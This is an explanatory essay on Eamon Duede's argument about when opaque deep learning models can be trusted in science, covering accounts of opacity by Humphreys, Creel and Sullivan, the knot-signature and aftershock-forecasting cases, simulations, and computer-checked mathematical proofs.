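# Eamon Duede on when opaque AI models can be trusted in science

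## What opacity means for Humphreys, Creel and Sullivan

Deep learning models are neural networks with many layers that learn their rules from data instead of getting them from a programmer. Scientists in nearly every empirical field now use them, although usually nobody can say what rule a given model uses to get from its input to its output. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), the philosopher of science Eamon Duede argues that this opacity matters mainly when scientists treat the output as a claim that needs justifying, or base a high-stakes decision on it. It need not do harm when the output only suggests what to study and the eventual finding is supported by other means.

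Purdue University lists Duede as an assistant professor of philosophy with a joint appointment in the Data Science and Learning Division of Argonne National Laboratory. He also leads a project called "AI & Evolving Disciplinary Norms of Inquiry", which studies whether general-purpose AI will enrich the ways different disciplines produce knowledge or make them alike. *Philosopher-Led Project on AI and Evolving Norms of Inquiry* (2025), on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gave the project a $250,000 grant. The foundation's grant record describes two workshops and a case study of the adoption of AI in formal mathematics.

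Duede thinks philosophers have been too pessimistic about deep learning because they have not looked at the full range of its uses in science. He adds in a footnote that scientists routinely underestimate the problem. He takes his account of opacity mostly from Paul Humphreys and Kathleen Creel, and he cites Emily Sullivan among the people who worry about it. The three do not all mean the same thing by opacity, and some of the differences affect how widely his argument applies.

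### Visible weights and unknown rules

Each artificial neuron in a network takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them over and over to reduce a loss, which measures how far the outputs miss the correct answers. In Duede's notation, some unknown function f generates the data, and training searches for an approximation f̂ with a low average loss:

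R(f̂) = E[L(f̂(X), Y)]

Here X stands for the inputs, Y for the correct outputs, L for the loss, and E for the average over the distribution of the training data. The formula does not require f̂ to consist of quantities a scientist would recognise.

Duede accepts that a trained neural network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense. Anyone with the file can read every weight, and the whole model is a nested function that a person could in principle work through by hand. But people lack an interpretation of it. He contrasts the network with a linear regression, where each variable corresponds to something observed. If a regression predicts blood pressure from age and weight, the coefficient on age gives the expected change in pressure per extra year, with weight held constant. A weight in the fourth layer of a network can't be interpreted this way, because the number it multiplies already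 mixes many inputs through several earlier layers.

The size of these models makes them more opaque. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, write that models typically have millions of weights, and the largest have trillions. They also point out that the models don't explicitly represent physical quantities, so it is very hard to tell which patterns in the data a prediction depends on.

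In a companion paper, *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022), Duede is not sure that the network contains a rule for researchers to find. He writes of the model's high-level logic "(if there is one)", and says that researchers who assume a readable algorithm have so far given no good reason for the assumption. If he is right, better tools might still fail to find a rule, because there may be no description of the network's behaviour much shorter than the list of weights.

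### Opacity relative to a person

Humphreys, a philosopher at the University of Virginia, was writing about computer simulation and not about deep learning. His definitions come from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), which appeared in print in 2009 and which most authors cite by that year. There are two of them:

- A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person X at a time t when at least one epistemically relevant element of it is something X does not know at t.
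- A process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X when X, being the kind of creature X is, could not know all of those elements.

Ordinary opacity is common. A program may be opaque to a student when she first opens it but not a few days later, once she has understood it, and it may have been transparent to its author all along. Essential opacity persists however long someone studies the process. Humphreys used a single term in his 2004 book, *Extending Ourselves*, and separated the two senses later because he had come to think the distinction useful. He considers most processes in computational science essentially opaque.

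Both definitions leave the word "relevant" vague. Humphreys says only that what counts as relevant will depend on the kind of process. He gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof, which one reader regards as part of the justification and another as too trivial to state. So two people could agree about who knows what and still disagree about whether a process is opaque. Claus Beisbart (2021) objects that the definition is too narrow and proposes treating opacity as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding.

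Duede says he is following Humphreys, but he calls a process epistemically opaque when it is "impossible for a scientist to know" all the factors relevant to licensing claims based on it. He drops Humphreys's reference to a time, replaces a particular person with any scientist, and requires that knowing be impossible, where Humphreys requires only that the person not know. Duede's definition is therefore much closer to essential opacity, although he uses the name for the ordinary kind. Buijsman and Durán, by contrast, apply Humphreys's weaker definition to machine learning and quote it exactly.

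The difference matters because Duede's evidence fits the weaker notion better. He argues that nobody can know which algorithm a network implements because the algorithm developed on its own during training. This shows only that nobody wrote the algorithm down, and people might still be able to work it out. In the companion paper he surveys techniques for interpreting networks and finds them fragile and limited to particular inputs, but that describes only what researchers have managed so far. He gives no argument that human nature rules out success. Perhaps he does not need one, since a scientist who has to justify a claim today needs the reasons today, and ordinary opacity already makes them unavailable.

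Duede's paraphrase also ties relevance to the licensing of claims, which Humphreys did not do; he left relevance open. Read strictly, Duede's version would mean that a network nobody uses to support a claim has no relevant elements and so is not opaque, yet he still calls such networks fully opaque. Presumably he means the claims a scientist might make based on the output, whether or not anyone makes them. On either reading, his definition already links opacity to justification before he begins his argument about uses.

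### Kinds of transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Creel starts from the idea that there are several kinds of knowledge about a computer system, and that a person can have some without the others. She focuses on the opacity that troubles skilled people even when they have full access to the system, rather than opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training.

Suppose a short program takes in a whole number and returns its factorial. The factorial of 7, written 7!, is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 5,040. The example comes from Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, which uses it for a different purpose.

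*Functional transparency*, which Duede calls algorithmic transparency, is knowledge of the high-level rule the program follows. Here the rule is to multiply all the whole numbers from 1 up to the input. Someone can know this without seeing the code.

*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the rule. One version of the program computes 7! by calling itself to find 6!, which requires 5!, and so on down to 1, and only then does the multiplications. Another version keeps a counter and a running product, which goes 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on. Both give the same answer, but someone who wants to stop the program halfway and check its progress will prefer the second.

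*Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, on one machine, with one set of data. If the machine stores whole numbers in 32 binary digits, the program will be right only up to 12!, because 13! is 6,227,020,800, which does not fit. For 13!, the program may return 1,932,053,504 without any warning, even though the rule is correct and the code may look correct. Creel's own example is cosmic rays, which can flip stored bits in telescopes carried by balloons, an error that reading the software will not reveal.

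The program could instead be a network trained on pairs of numbers and their factorials. Its owner would know how the training worked, could read the weights, and could follow the number 7 through the layers to the output, but she still could not say whether anything in the network amounts to multiplication. Creel distinguishes the algorithm that guides the learning, which people know, from the algorithm that results, which they generally do not. She concludes that deep networks lack functional transparency, though she allows that people know, in a sense, how the algorithm is realised in smaller networks.

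Duede also says that networks lack structural transparency, because we cannot see how the weights realise an algorithm if we do not know which algorithm the network has learned. This inference is natural, but it seems to conflict with Creel's claim that each kind of transparency can exist without the others. Creel's claim may be wrong, since it is hard to see how someone could know how a rule is realised without knowing what the rule is.

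Humphreys proposed in his 2004 book that where opacity cannot be eliminated, scientists should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Creel replies first that the people involved want transparency. At the Large Hadron Collider, detectors register some 600 million particle collisions a second, and software discards all but about 100. Some physicists called the prospect of letting deep learning make that choice "a nightmare", because they could not check why it had discarded an event. Doctors, too, often decline to use diagnostic software that gives no reasons, even where it has been shown to reduce error.

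She then argues that they are right to want it, and gives two reasons. One concerns explanation. On mechanistic accounts, explaining something means identifying its parts and the causal relations among them, which a person who sees only inputs and outputs cannot do. Duede quotes her as saying that such access "is not a sufficient basis for explanation" but omits the rest of her sentence, "on some leading accounts of scientific explanation". Her claim therefore depends on a theory of explanation, and a reader who rejects mechanistic accounts, and any others that make the same demand, need not accept it.

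Her other reason is the detection of artifacts, meaning results or behaviour that a system's designers did not expect or want. This reason does not depend on any theory of explanation, and it seems to be the stronger one. Often the only way to verify a computation is by another computation, so researchers have to find errors by looking inside the system. Creel describes how Google researchers worked backwards from an image classifier to produce pictures of what it would classify as a dumbbell. The pictures included arms, apparently because the training photographs had mostly shown dumbbells in people's hands. The researchers would have been unlikely to guess this from the classifier's record of correct answers.

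In that example, the researchers learned something about the training data and its effect, which Creel counts as run transparency, without recovering the network's overall rule. She recommends looking for whichever kind of transparency suits the task and accepting a partial version when the full one is out of reach. Her demand is therefore less sweeping than it looks in Duede's quotation. He presents her as holding that transparency is essential to using these systems well, and he has some basis for this, since she does write that scientists, modellers and the public all "require" it.

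### Understanding a phenomenon through an opaque model

Sullivan asks whether people can use a model to understand something in the world when they do not understand the model. Sullivan begins with the economist Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregated neighbourhoods. Two types of actor occupy a grid, and each actor wants at least 30% of its neighbours to be of its own type. A dissatisfied actor moves to the nearest empty square. This repeats until nobody moves, and the grid ends up segregated.

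Schelling could run his model with coins on a checkerboard. Others have programmed it in many ways, and someone who wants to understand segregation doesn't need to know which way was used. By itself, the model shows only how segregation *could* arise from mild individual preferences. It explains segregation in an actual city only if such preferences drive people's moves there, and establishing that takes evidence from outside the model. For years there was no such evidence, until surveys and tests in the early 1990s supplied a limited amount.

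Sullivan uses the term *link uncertainty* for a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is meant to explain. She argues that link uncertainty is the main limit on the understanding people can get from a model, not the model's complexity or its being a black box. She extends this argument to deep learning with cases from medicine and face recognition.

Sullivan makes one large exception. If people know only a model's inputs and outputs, their understanding will be very limited unless background knowledge fills the gap. A sealed box that returns factorials is harmless to someone who already knows what a factorial is. She and Creel both think that a completely opaque box explains little, but they disagree about how much the missing knowledge of a trained network matters. Sullivan says that deep networks are not sealed boxes, because their makers choose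 the architecture and the training method, test the result on new data, and can apply saliency methods, which estimate which inputs most affect an output. She grants that saliency methods yield only approximations but thinks that this is enough. In the companion paper, Duede cites her admission but concludes that approximations are not enough for a different purpose, because approximations for particular inputs do not show scientists when the model as a whole is reliable.

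A critic might question the step from Schelling's checkerboard model to neural networks. Schelling's model is functionally transparent in Creel's sense, because everyone knows its rule and the details that don't matter are details of how the rule is implemented. With a deep network, people don't know the learned rule itself. So the checkerboard is good evidence that structural opacity can be harmless, but weaker evidence about functional opacity. Sullivan would reply that knowing how the network was trained and roughly what it responds to is knowledge at a high enough level. That may be true for some questions, but the checkerboard alone cannot establish it.

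Duede's citation of Sullivan is odd, given her thesis. He writes that, according to the literature, a lack of transparency severely limits scientists' ability to explain and understand why networks make the suggestions they do, and he cites her for "understanding". The citation is defensible if read literally, because Sullivan agrees that black boxes can get in the way of understanding how a *model* works. But her main point is that this need not stop anyone from understanding the phenomenon it represents, and a reader who knew her only from Duede's sentence would not guess that.

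His footnotes do not correct this. One lists Humphreys's 2004 book, a paper on climate models by Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, and a paper on machine learning and realism by Giles Hooker and Cliff Hooker as exceptions to the view that transparency is essential. It omits Sullivan, though she could reasonably be included. Even so, her work would not straightforwardly support Duede's argument, because she is writing about understanding and he is writing about justification. She notes that people in machine learning often use "explanation" to mean the justification of a decision, and that she does not use it that way.

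## Knots and aftershocks, where a model only suggests what to study

Duede's argument depends on what counts as a reason for believing a claim. Scientists who report a network's output as a finding must give reasons for believing it, and nobody can check those reasons if they lie in the network's learned rule. But when the output only leads scientists to a hypothesis that they then prove or test by other means, the learned rule is not among the reasons for believing the hypothesis.

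Duede explains this with a distinction philosophers have drawn since Hans Reichenbach in 1938. In the context of discovery, people find ideas and choose which to study, while in the context of justification they test a claim and defend it as knowledge. A mathematical proof is no weaker if the idea for it came from a dream. Duede notes that some philosophers divide the context of discovery into having an idea and pursuing it. His cases are mostly about pursuit, because the researchers already suspected a connection and wanted to know whether it was worth studying.

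His scheme for keeping a network within the context of discovery has five steps:

1. Scientists assume that some function f connects two phenomena.
2. They build a dataset that represents the connection.
3. They train a network, f̂, to approximate f.
4. They examine how f̂ behaves.
5. They go back over steps 2 to 4 as often as they need to, and formulate and refine a hypothesis of their own, f\*.

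They must then justify f\* "by means distinct from those used to produce it". Duede sets a much lower standard for the network, which he thinks can guide what they pursue if it predicts well on data held back from training.

### The signature of a knot

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots by their invariants, quantities that stay the same when the loop bends or stretches. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Others are hyperbolic and describe the geometry of the space around the knot. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) looked for a link between the two kinds. The team included mathematicians and researchers at the AI company DeepMind.

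They trained a network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. It gave the right answer for 78% of the knots in a held-out test set, against 25% by chance, and it never missed by more than 2. They then applied a saliency method. For each input xᵢ they calculated

rᵢ = (1/|X|) Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

which is the size of the loss's response to a small change in that input, averaged over all the knots in the dataset X. Three inputs stood out. Two were the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, the meridional translation, and the third was the longitudinal translation λ. A new network that received only these three did as well as the first.

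Both quantities describe a tube around the knot. If someone cuts the tube's surface open and lays it flat, it forms a parallelogram, with μ as the side that goes round the knot and λ as the side that runs along it. The mathematicians combined the two into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ)

Re stands for the real part, and the slope measures how far the parallelogram is from having right angles. The slope is close to twice the signature. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the knot 12a52, where λ is 27.72 and μ is −1.28 + 0.51i. Its slope is about −18.6, and twice its signature of −8 is −16.

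Their first conjecture was that the gap between the two could not exceed a limit set by the volume of the space around the knot:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

Here σ is the signature, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Several large datasets supported the conjecture, but it was false. The team built about 36,000 unusual knots from braids to test it, and some of them broke the limit. The mathematicians then brought in another invariant, the injectivity radius inj(K), which is small where the space around the knot is pinched. They proved that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

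|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) inj(K)⁻³

The proof constructs a surface with the knot as its edge and uses the volume and the injectivity radius to limit how complicated that surface is. It then applies an older theorem that lets mathematicians calculate the signature from any such surface. The proof doesn't use the network, so a reader who has never heard of the network can check every line. Duede is therefore right about justification in this case.

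### Whether the saliency step was an explanation

Duede considers the objection that the researchers did not leave the network opaque, because using a saliency method to find out which inputs mattered looks like interpretation. He answers that they applied the method to the input layer, which was already transparent. He adds that they could have searched through combinations of inputs for the most predictive ones, so saliency only saved computing time.

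The first answer does not work because we can know what the inputs are without knowing which of them the network relies on. The derivative in the saliency formula also depends on the weights in every layer.

The point about searching is stronger. A dozen inputs give only 220 sets of three, and the team could train a network within hours on one machine. But the mathematicians would have learned the same kind of thing from a search as they did from saliency, namely which inputs the prediction needs. Davies and colleagues list one such search, stepwise feature selection, among the "attribution techniques" that explain a prediction. DeepMind (2021) credits attribution techniques with guiding the mathematician Marc Lackenby to the natural slope. Duede could reply that a search compares only the scores of opaque networks, so nobody learns the rule inside them. That is true, and it supports his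 claim that the learned rule could stay unknown. But it does not show that the discovery could have been made without any explanation of the output, and I think it probably could not have happened as it did without one.

His answer also depends on there being few inputs. Duede does not discuss a second result in the same *Nature* paper, from a branch of algebra called representation theory. The input was a graph with as many as 362,880 nodes, and saliency led the mathematicians to a class of edges they had not expected to matter. Nobody could have searched every part of a graph that size, so saliency did more than save time. Duede's argument about justification still applies, because the mathematicians proved the resulting theorem.

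The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, doubts that the knot result needed deep learning. He breaks the project into eleven steps and finds machine learning in two of them. The data had a dozen inputs, three of them relevant, and millions of examples, so he thinks conventional statistics would probably have found the pattern, and he sees little reason to use a network with 200,000 parameters. He considers the network's role in the second result much larger. If the knot theorem is meant as an example, his argument counts against Duede's claim that scientists routinely use deep learning to achieve breakthroughs far beyond what they could have managed without it, though it doesn't affect Duede's claim about justification.

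### Forecasting aftershocks

Duede's other case is *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (DeVries, Viégas and colleagues, 2018). Seismologists had good empirical laws for how large aftershocks get and how quickly they die away, but found it harder to forecast where they would happen. The team divided the ground around each main earthquake into cubes 5 km on a side and trained a network to predict which cubes would contain an aftershock within a year. Its inputs described how the earthquake had changed the stress in each cube.

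They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen aftershock cube gets a higher score than a randomly chosen quiet one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The standard theoretical measure, Coulomb failure stress change, scored 0.583, and the network scored 0.849. Because aftershock cubes are rare, only about 6% of the cubes the network flagged at a score threshold of 0.5 contained aftershocks, so its AUC does not mean that 85% of its forecasts were right.

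The team then compared the network's forecast for idealised faults with 40 physical measures. Three of these measures each accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the forecast: the maximum change in shear stress, the von Mises yield criterion (a measure of distortion engineers use to predict when a material will give way), and the sum of the absolute values of the six numbers that describe the stress change at a point.

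Duede holds that the network's accuracy gave scientists reason to think theory could improve, and that the comparison showed them where to look. The improved theory is then justified independently of the network, because it fits physical principles, helps explain aftershocks and predicts them better than the old theory did. He adds that this case, unlike the knot case, involved no interpretive step.

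Duede's description differs from the original paper in important ways. He says geophysicists had not considered the three quantities relevant, but DeVries and colleagues say earlier studies had already used several such measures successfully, and they describe only the sum of absolute values as new. They also call the learned pattern "physically interpretable", and comparing a forecast with 40 known quantities seems to be a way of interpreting it, even if nobody looks at the weights. Duede also notes that none of the three quantities is among the network's inputs, but the new one is the sum of six inputs, the absolute values of the stress components.

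### One neuron instead of 13,451 parameters

The network had 13,451 adjustable parameters. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network for aftershock pattern forecasting*, replaced it with a logistic regression, which amounts to a single artificial neuron. With two parameters and one stress measure, such as the sum of absolute values, the regression matched the network's AUC of 0.85. *Nature* published their reply that October as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*.

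They also tried a version without any stress calculation. It uses the distance r from the fault rupture and the average slip d of the main earthquake, both in metres:

Pr = 1 / (1 + exp(−[10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d]))

With a slip of 1 m, a cube 10 km away scores about 0.71 and one 50 km away about 0.33. These scores are for ranking cubes and are not real frequencies, because the training data contained as many aftershock cubes as quiet ones. This version has three parameters and an AUC of 0.86.

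Brendan Meade, who co-wrote the original study, was unimpressed. Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019) quotes him as saying that approximation by a simpler model was "a core result of our paper". He has a point, because the original paper reports AUCs of about 0.847 for two of the stress measures on their own. But Mignan and Broccardo say that largely the same team had already obtained about 0.85 with these measures in 2017, before the network study. If so, the network did not lead anyone to these measures.

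Duede does not mention the exchange. It doesn't undermine his argument about justification, since anyone can calculate the stress measures and test them without the network, but it badly weakens the case as an example of discovery. It also makes the improved theory seem less substantial. If distance and slip forecast aftershocks as well as stress does, the stress measures may score well mainly because they fall off with distance from the fault. Seismologists already accepted that aftershocks thin out in this way, as Mignan (2019) points out in *Forecasting aftershocks*. Unlike the knot theorem, which has been proved, the aftershock result consists of three correlations with no agreed explanation. Deep learning may still be useful in seismology, since later networks have outperformed a conventional forecasting model, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *AI predicts how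 many earthquake aftershocks will strike*.

### Errors that never reach the justification

Rajiv Shah, a data scientist, had a different complaint about the aftershock study. He argued that it suffered from data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training and inflates the score. He recounts in *Stand Up for Best Practices*, on Towards Data Science, that *Nature* declined to correct the study because the team was using machine learning as a "tool to extract insight into the natural world" and was not concerned with the details of algorithm design. This defence against criticism of the model relies on something close to Duede's distinction.

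I don't think the defence is good enough in general. If a network's score is the reason for pursuing an idea, an inflated score weakens that reason, whatever happens later. The complaint is less serious for the aftershock study than it would be for most, because the stress measures have no trained parameters for leakage to affect, and they still scored about 0.847.

Creel's concern about artifacts therefore applies to discovery too. An undetected artifact can lead researchers to pursue a false hypothesis. Trying to prove it or test it by experiment will probably expose the mistake, but only after they have spent time on it. The opposite error is harder to catch. If a fault in the data makes a network perform no better than chance, the team may drop a true conjecture, and the mistake goes uncorrected because nobody then tries to prove it. Davies and colleagues warn that a network's failure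 to find a pattern does not show that there is none.

The comparison with existing theory can also mislead. Mignan suggests that the Coulomb measure's score of 0.583 may reflect how the team calculated stress, and that another calculation might raise it to about 0.85. He calls this speculation. If he is right, the gap that was supposed to show that theory needed work was an artifact of the stress calculation, and examining the network's inner workings would not have revealed this.

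Duede might grant much of this. He says scientists want their methods of discovery to be as reliable as possible, and that success on held-out data is "perhaps" enough to establish that reliability. But a model can succeed on held-out data by relying on an artifact that appears in both the training and the test data. Creel's dumbbell classifier would have done well on new photographs as long as they also showed arms.

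### When an idea is worth pursuing

In *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025) criticize philosophers for assuming, without explanation, that networks can justify pursuing an idea. They consider Duede's appeal to held-out data a good start but incomplete, because a network may rely on shortcuts that fail on new kinds of data, and because scientists also judge a suggestion by whether it fits what they already know.

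Their own account is economic. The pursuitworthiness of a hypothesis H is the expected epistemic value of pursuing it minus the expected practical cost:

P(H) = EEV(p(H)) − EPC(p(H))

Here p(H) is the decision to pursue H. Pursuit can end with scientists accepting H, rejecting it or remaining undecided. The expected value of pursuit is the sum of the values of these outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given pursuit. The expected cost is calculated the same way.

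Suppose that accepting a certain hypothesis would be worth 100 units to a laboratory, rejecting it 10 and remaining undecided nothing, and that the work costs the same however it turns out. A network could help in either of two ways:

| | Accept / reject / undecided | Expected value | Cost | P(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 10% / 50% / 40% | 15 | 20 | −5 |
| Network makes H more plausible | 30% / 40% / 30% | 34 | 20 | +14 |
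| Network makes the work cheaper | 10% / 50% / 40% | 15 | 8 | +7 |

The numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. Subtracting cost from value requires measuring knowledge and money on the same scale, and the three philosophers do not provide one. They present the model as a way to organise judgements, not as a description of how scientists decide.

If the network in the second row owes its score to leaked data, the true probabilities are still those in the first row, and the laboratory thinks the project is worth +14 when it is worth −5. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues call such mistakes "illusions of pursuitworthiness", and they call this kind spurious plausibility. An idea can also look more fruitful than it is, or attract people because a model has made it easy to pursue, while slower and more useful work goes undone. They do not estimate how often any of this happens. Their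 definition covers only ideas that scientists overrate, so it leaves out true conjectures that a team wrongly abandons.

The formula may also explain why opacity did so little harm in the knot case. A false lead there used up some computing and some mathematicians' time, and the team could test its first conjecture by generating more knots. A group that would have to run a clinical trial to test a network's suggestion risks much more, and good results on held-out data may not be enough reason to start the trial.

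## Simulations and proofs that no person can survey

Scientists who prove or test a hypothesis for themselves don't need to trust the computer that suggested it. But a simulation's output is itself the result, and nobody can follow every step of the calculation behind it. The philosopher Iñaki San Pedro says there is "general agreement" that epistemic opacity is a central feature of simulations. Duede disagrees, departing from Humphreys on this point.

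### Known rules and unseen runs

Humphreys considers computational science philosophically new because its methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". Philosophers from Locke to Kuhn wrote about knowledge that people acquire with their own senses and reasoning. Now machines do part of the work, and people have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. Humphreys calls this problem the anthropocentric predicament.

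Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had read similar claims in his 2004 book and thought them overblown. In *The Philosophy of Simulation*, they argue that simulations "raise few if any new philosophical problems". They leave it to mathematicians to determine whether the computer's answers are close enough to the true solutions of the equations. They consider it a serious question whether the equations describe the world, but one that arises equally for a model solved with pencil and paper.

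They give the example of a pendulum with a hinge in its arm. When the hinge is locked, it is an ordinary pendulum whose equation has an exact solution, but when the hinge is free, only numerical methods work. They see no change in how the model relates to the world, because the symbols for angle, momentum and position mean the same in both cases.

They do concede that simulations bring one new difficulty. When a pencil-and-paper model disagrees with the data, its assumptions must be wrong, unless someone has made a mistake. When a simulation disagrees, the assumptions or the algorithm may be wrong. Two errors may even cancel out, so that the simulation fits the data for the wrong reasons.

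In his 2022 companion paper, Duede presents Frigg and Reiss as answering Humphreys's worry about opacity. But Humphreys's article is a reply to theirs, and in it he complains that they never mention opacity, so the argument Duede gives is largely his own.

Duede sorts instruments by what makes them reliable. A thermometer is *physically mediated*, meaning a causal process connects it to the world. People can rely on that process without understanding it. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody at the time could explain refraction adequately. A simulation is *theoretically mediated*, meaning it carries out a procedure people designed from principles. To rely on one, scientists must know what the procedure is, how it works and how to implement it. They must also know which principles it puts into practice and when those principles apply.

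Suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and shrinks at a rate equal to its current size, so that dx/dt = −x. A simple program multiplies x by (1 − h) for each time step of length h. With h = 0.1, it gives 0.349 after one unit of time, while the exact answer is 0.368. Halving h gives 0.358 and roughly halves the error. With h = 3, however, x goes 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, although the real quantity approaches zero. Mathematicians can prove that h must be less than 2 for the program's answers to approach zero too. Someone who knows this can judge a run of a billion steps without looking at any of them.

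This is why Duede tolerates scientists' lack of run transparency, or knowledge of what happened when a simulation ran on a particular occasion. He asks only that they have good grounds for the equations and the numerical method, and that they be reasonably certain the computer represents the equations accurately.

A trained network meets some of his conditions. People know that it passes weighted sums from layer to layer, and they can implement it. But they don't know what principles it has learned, if any, so they can't work out anything like the limit on h. A network trained to predict x might fail at values nobody had tested, and its users would have no theorem they could use to foresee the failure.

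Duede also points out that someone could in principle carry out a simulation by hand. But he accepts that a network is also just a mathematical function, so this cannot be what separates simulations from networks. His argument depends entirely on the known principles.

### What Humphreys could answer

Humphreys died in 2022, the year Duede's paper appeared, but his earlier writing suggests a reply. He called the idea that people could in principle work out everything in a simulation without computers a "philosophical fantasy", and he wanted philosophers to ask what people can do in practice. Someone who knows the rule for x still doesn't know a billion intermediate values, so Humphreys could still call a long simulation run opaque. Duede would say that those values are irrelevant to justifying the result, and Humphreys's definition does not settle what is relevant.

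He could also doubt that scientists usually meet Duede's conditions. He notes that many simulations contain large amounts of old code and that research teams delegate much authority to programmers. The scientist who reports the result may not know whether the program represents the equations accurately. The difficulty that Frigg and Reiss concede makes this worse, because scientists who can only test the model and algorithm together against data lack separate grounds for trusting each. Duede's view seems right about a short program that uses a well-understood method, but optimistic about a large one.

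Even so, Humphreys had already drawn a distinction that helps Duede. *Extending Ourselves* says that a computation may be opaque because it is too fast for people to follow or because no explicit algorithm links its inputs to its outputs. A conventional simulation is opaque only for the first reason, while a trained network is opaque for both. In *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Amir Moradifam (2026) similarly contrasts computer proofs that have too many steps for a person to check with AI models whose internal process nobody can interpret.

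### The Four Color Theorem

The Four Color Theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 graphs, which are diagrams of points joined by lines, and a supercomputer spent over a month checking them. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) describe the task as confirming that four colours suffice for each graph. The program had to show that none of the graphs could occur in a smallest map needing more than four colours, but their argument doesn't depend on this simplification. Nobody has found a proof that people can check without a computer.

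The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians therefore know the theorem only empirically. In his view, their reasoning includes the premise that "carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims". Nobody can establish by pure reason that a piece of equipment is reliable.

Duede and his co-author, Kevin Davey, side with Tyler Burge, who argued in 1998 that Appel and Haken's knowledge was a priori, meaning that its justification does not depend on empirical considerations. Burge compares the computer to memory. A mathematician in the middle of a proof may recall that she proved a lemma that morning, and carry on without first testing her memory. Her proof includes no premise about how good her memory is. Her theorem rests on the reasoning she remembers. Burge calls memory a *rational resource* and thinks people are entitled to trust such resources unless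 they have a reason for doubt.

On this view, Appel and Haken's program is also a rational resource, because it does what they would have done themselves, only faster. At any moment they could in principle have said which graph it had reached and what it was checking. Duede and Davey call such a process *mathematically transparent*. Mathematical transparency requires knowing the rules and how the code carries them out, but not the details of the individual run.

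An obvious objection is that people had to test the computer before they could trust it. Duede and Davey reply that the tests showed that the machine could do Appel and Haken's reasoning for them, but that this reasoning is still the ground for believing the theorem. Their reply is persuasive as long as nothing goes wrong. If someone finds a fault in the machine, the entitlement lapses, and restoring it may take the kind of evidence Tymoczko had in mind.

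### A network that has never made a mistake

Duede and Davey then imagine a network trained to tell whether a graph can be coloured with four colours. It has never misclassified one. Given the 1,834 graphs, it classifies them all as four-colourable in about a minute. They say the mathematician now has a strong inductive reason to believe the theorem, but not mathematical knowledge, because she does not know what algorithm the network followed and so cannot regard it as having done her reasoning for her. Burge says much the same of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A good record gives people only an inductive reason to believe what the genius tells them.

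The inductive reason may be weaker than it sounds, because the theorem depends on the network being right about all 1,834 graphs. Even if the network had made no mistakes on 10,000 test graphs, its error rate could still be about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, if errors were independent, the chance of at least one error among the 1,834 graphs would be about 42%.

Their next case, a real one, concerns cap sets. A *cap set* is a collection of points, each a list of n digits that can be 0, 1 or 2. No three different points in it may add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, the points 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, but adding 22 would spoil it, because 00, 11 and 22 add up to 3 in both positions. For n = 8 there are 6,561 points, and the largest cap set anyone had found contained 496. Researchers had a language model write short programs to build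 cap sets, scored the results automatically, and fed earlier programs back to the model to improve on. Eventually one program produced a cap set of 512 points.

Nobody knows how the model produced that program, but mathematicians verified the set. They therefore know a priori that a cap set of this size exists, though not that it is the largest possible. People likewise proved the knot theorem themselves, after a network had guided them.

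Duede and Davey draw two main conclusions:

- People can acquire a priori mathematical knowledge directly from a computer's output only if what the computer does is mathematically transparent to them. An opaque model gives them at most an inductive reason for belief, unless they check a proof, example or counterexample that it produces.
- People can acquire such knowledge indirectly from an opaque model if it stores a proof and a mathematically transparent program checks that proof. This holds even when the proof is too long for any person to check.

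### Checking the proof instead of explaining the model

The second conclusion depends on the following steps:

1. An opaque model outputs a claim X and a supposed proof of it, written in a formal language as a series of small steps.
2. People write a checker that confirms that the proof starts from accepted axioms and that every step follows by a permitted rule. One such rule, modus ponens, allows Q to follow from P together with "if P, then Q".
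3. The checker goes through the whole proof and finds no error. Because it works as a person would, only faster, people know a priori that a correct proof of X exists, just as Appel and Haken knew their result.
4. If a correct proof of X exists, X is true. So people know X.

None of these steps depends on the model being reliable. Even if it had produced the proof by luck, the argument would be just as good. If the model output X without storing a proof, the checker would have nothing to check, and people would again have to judge the model by its record.

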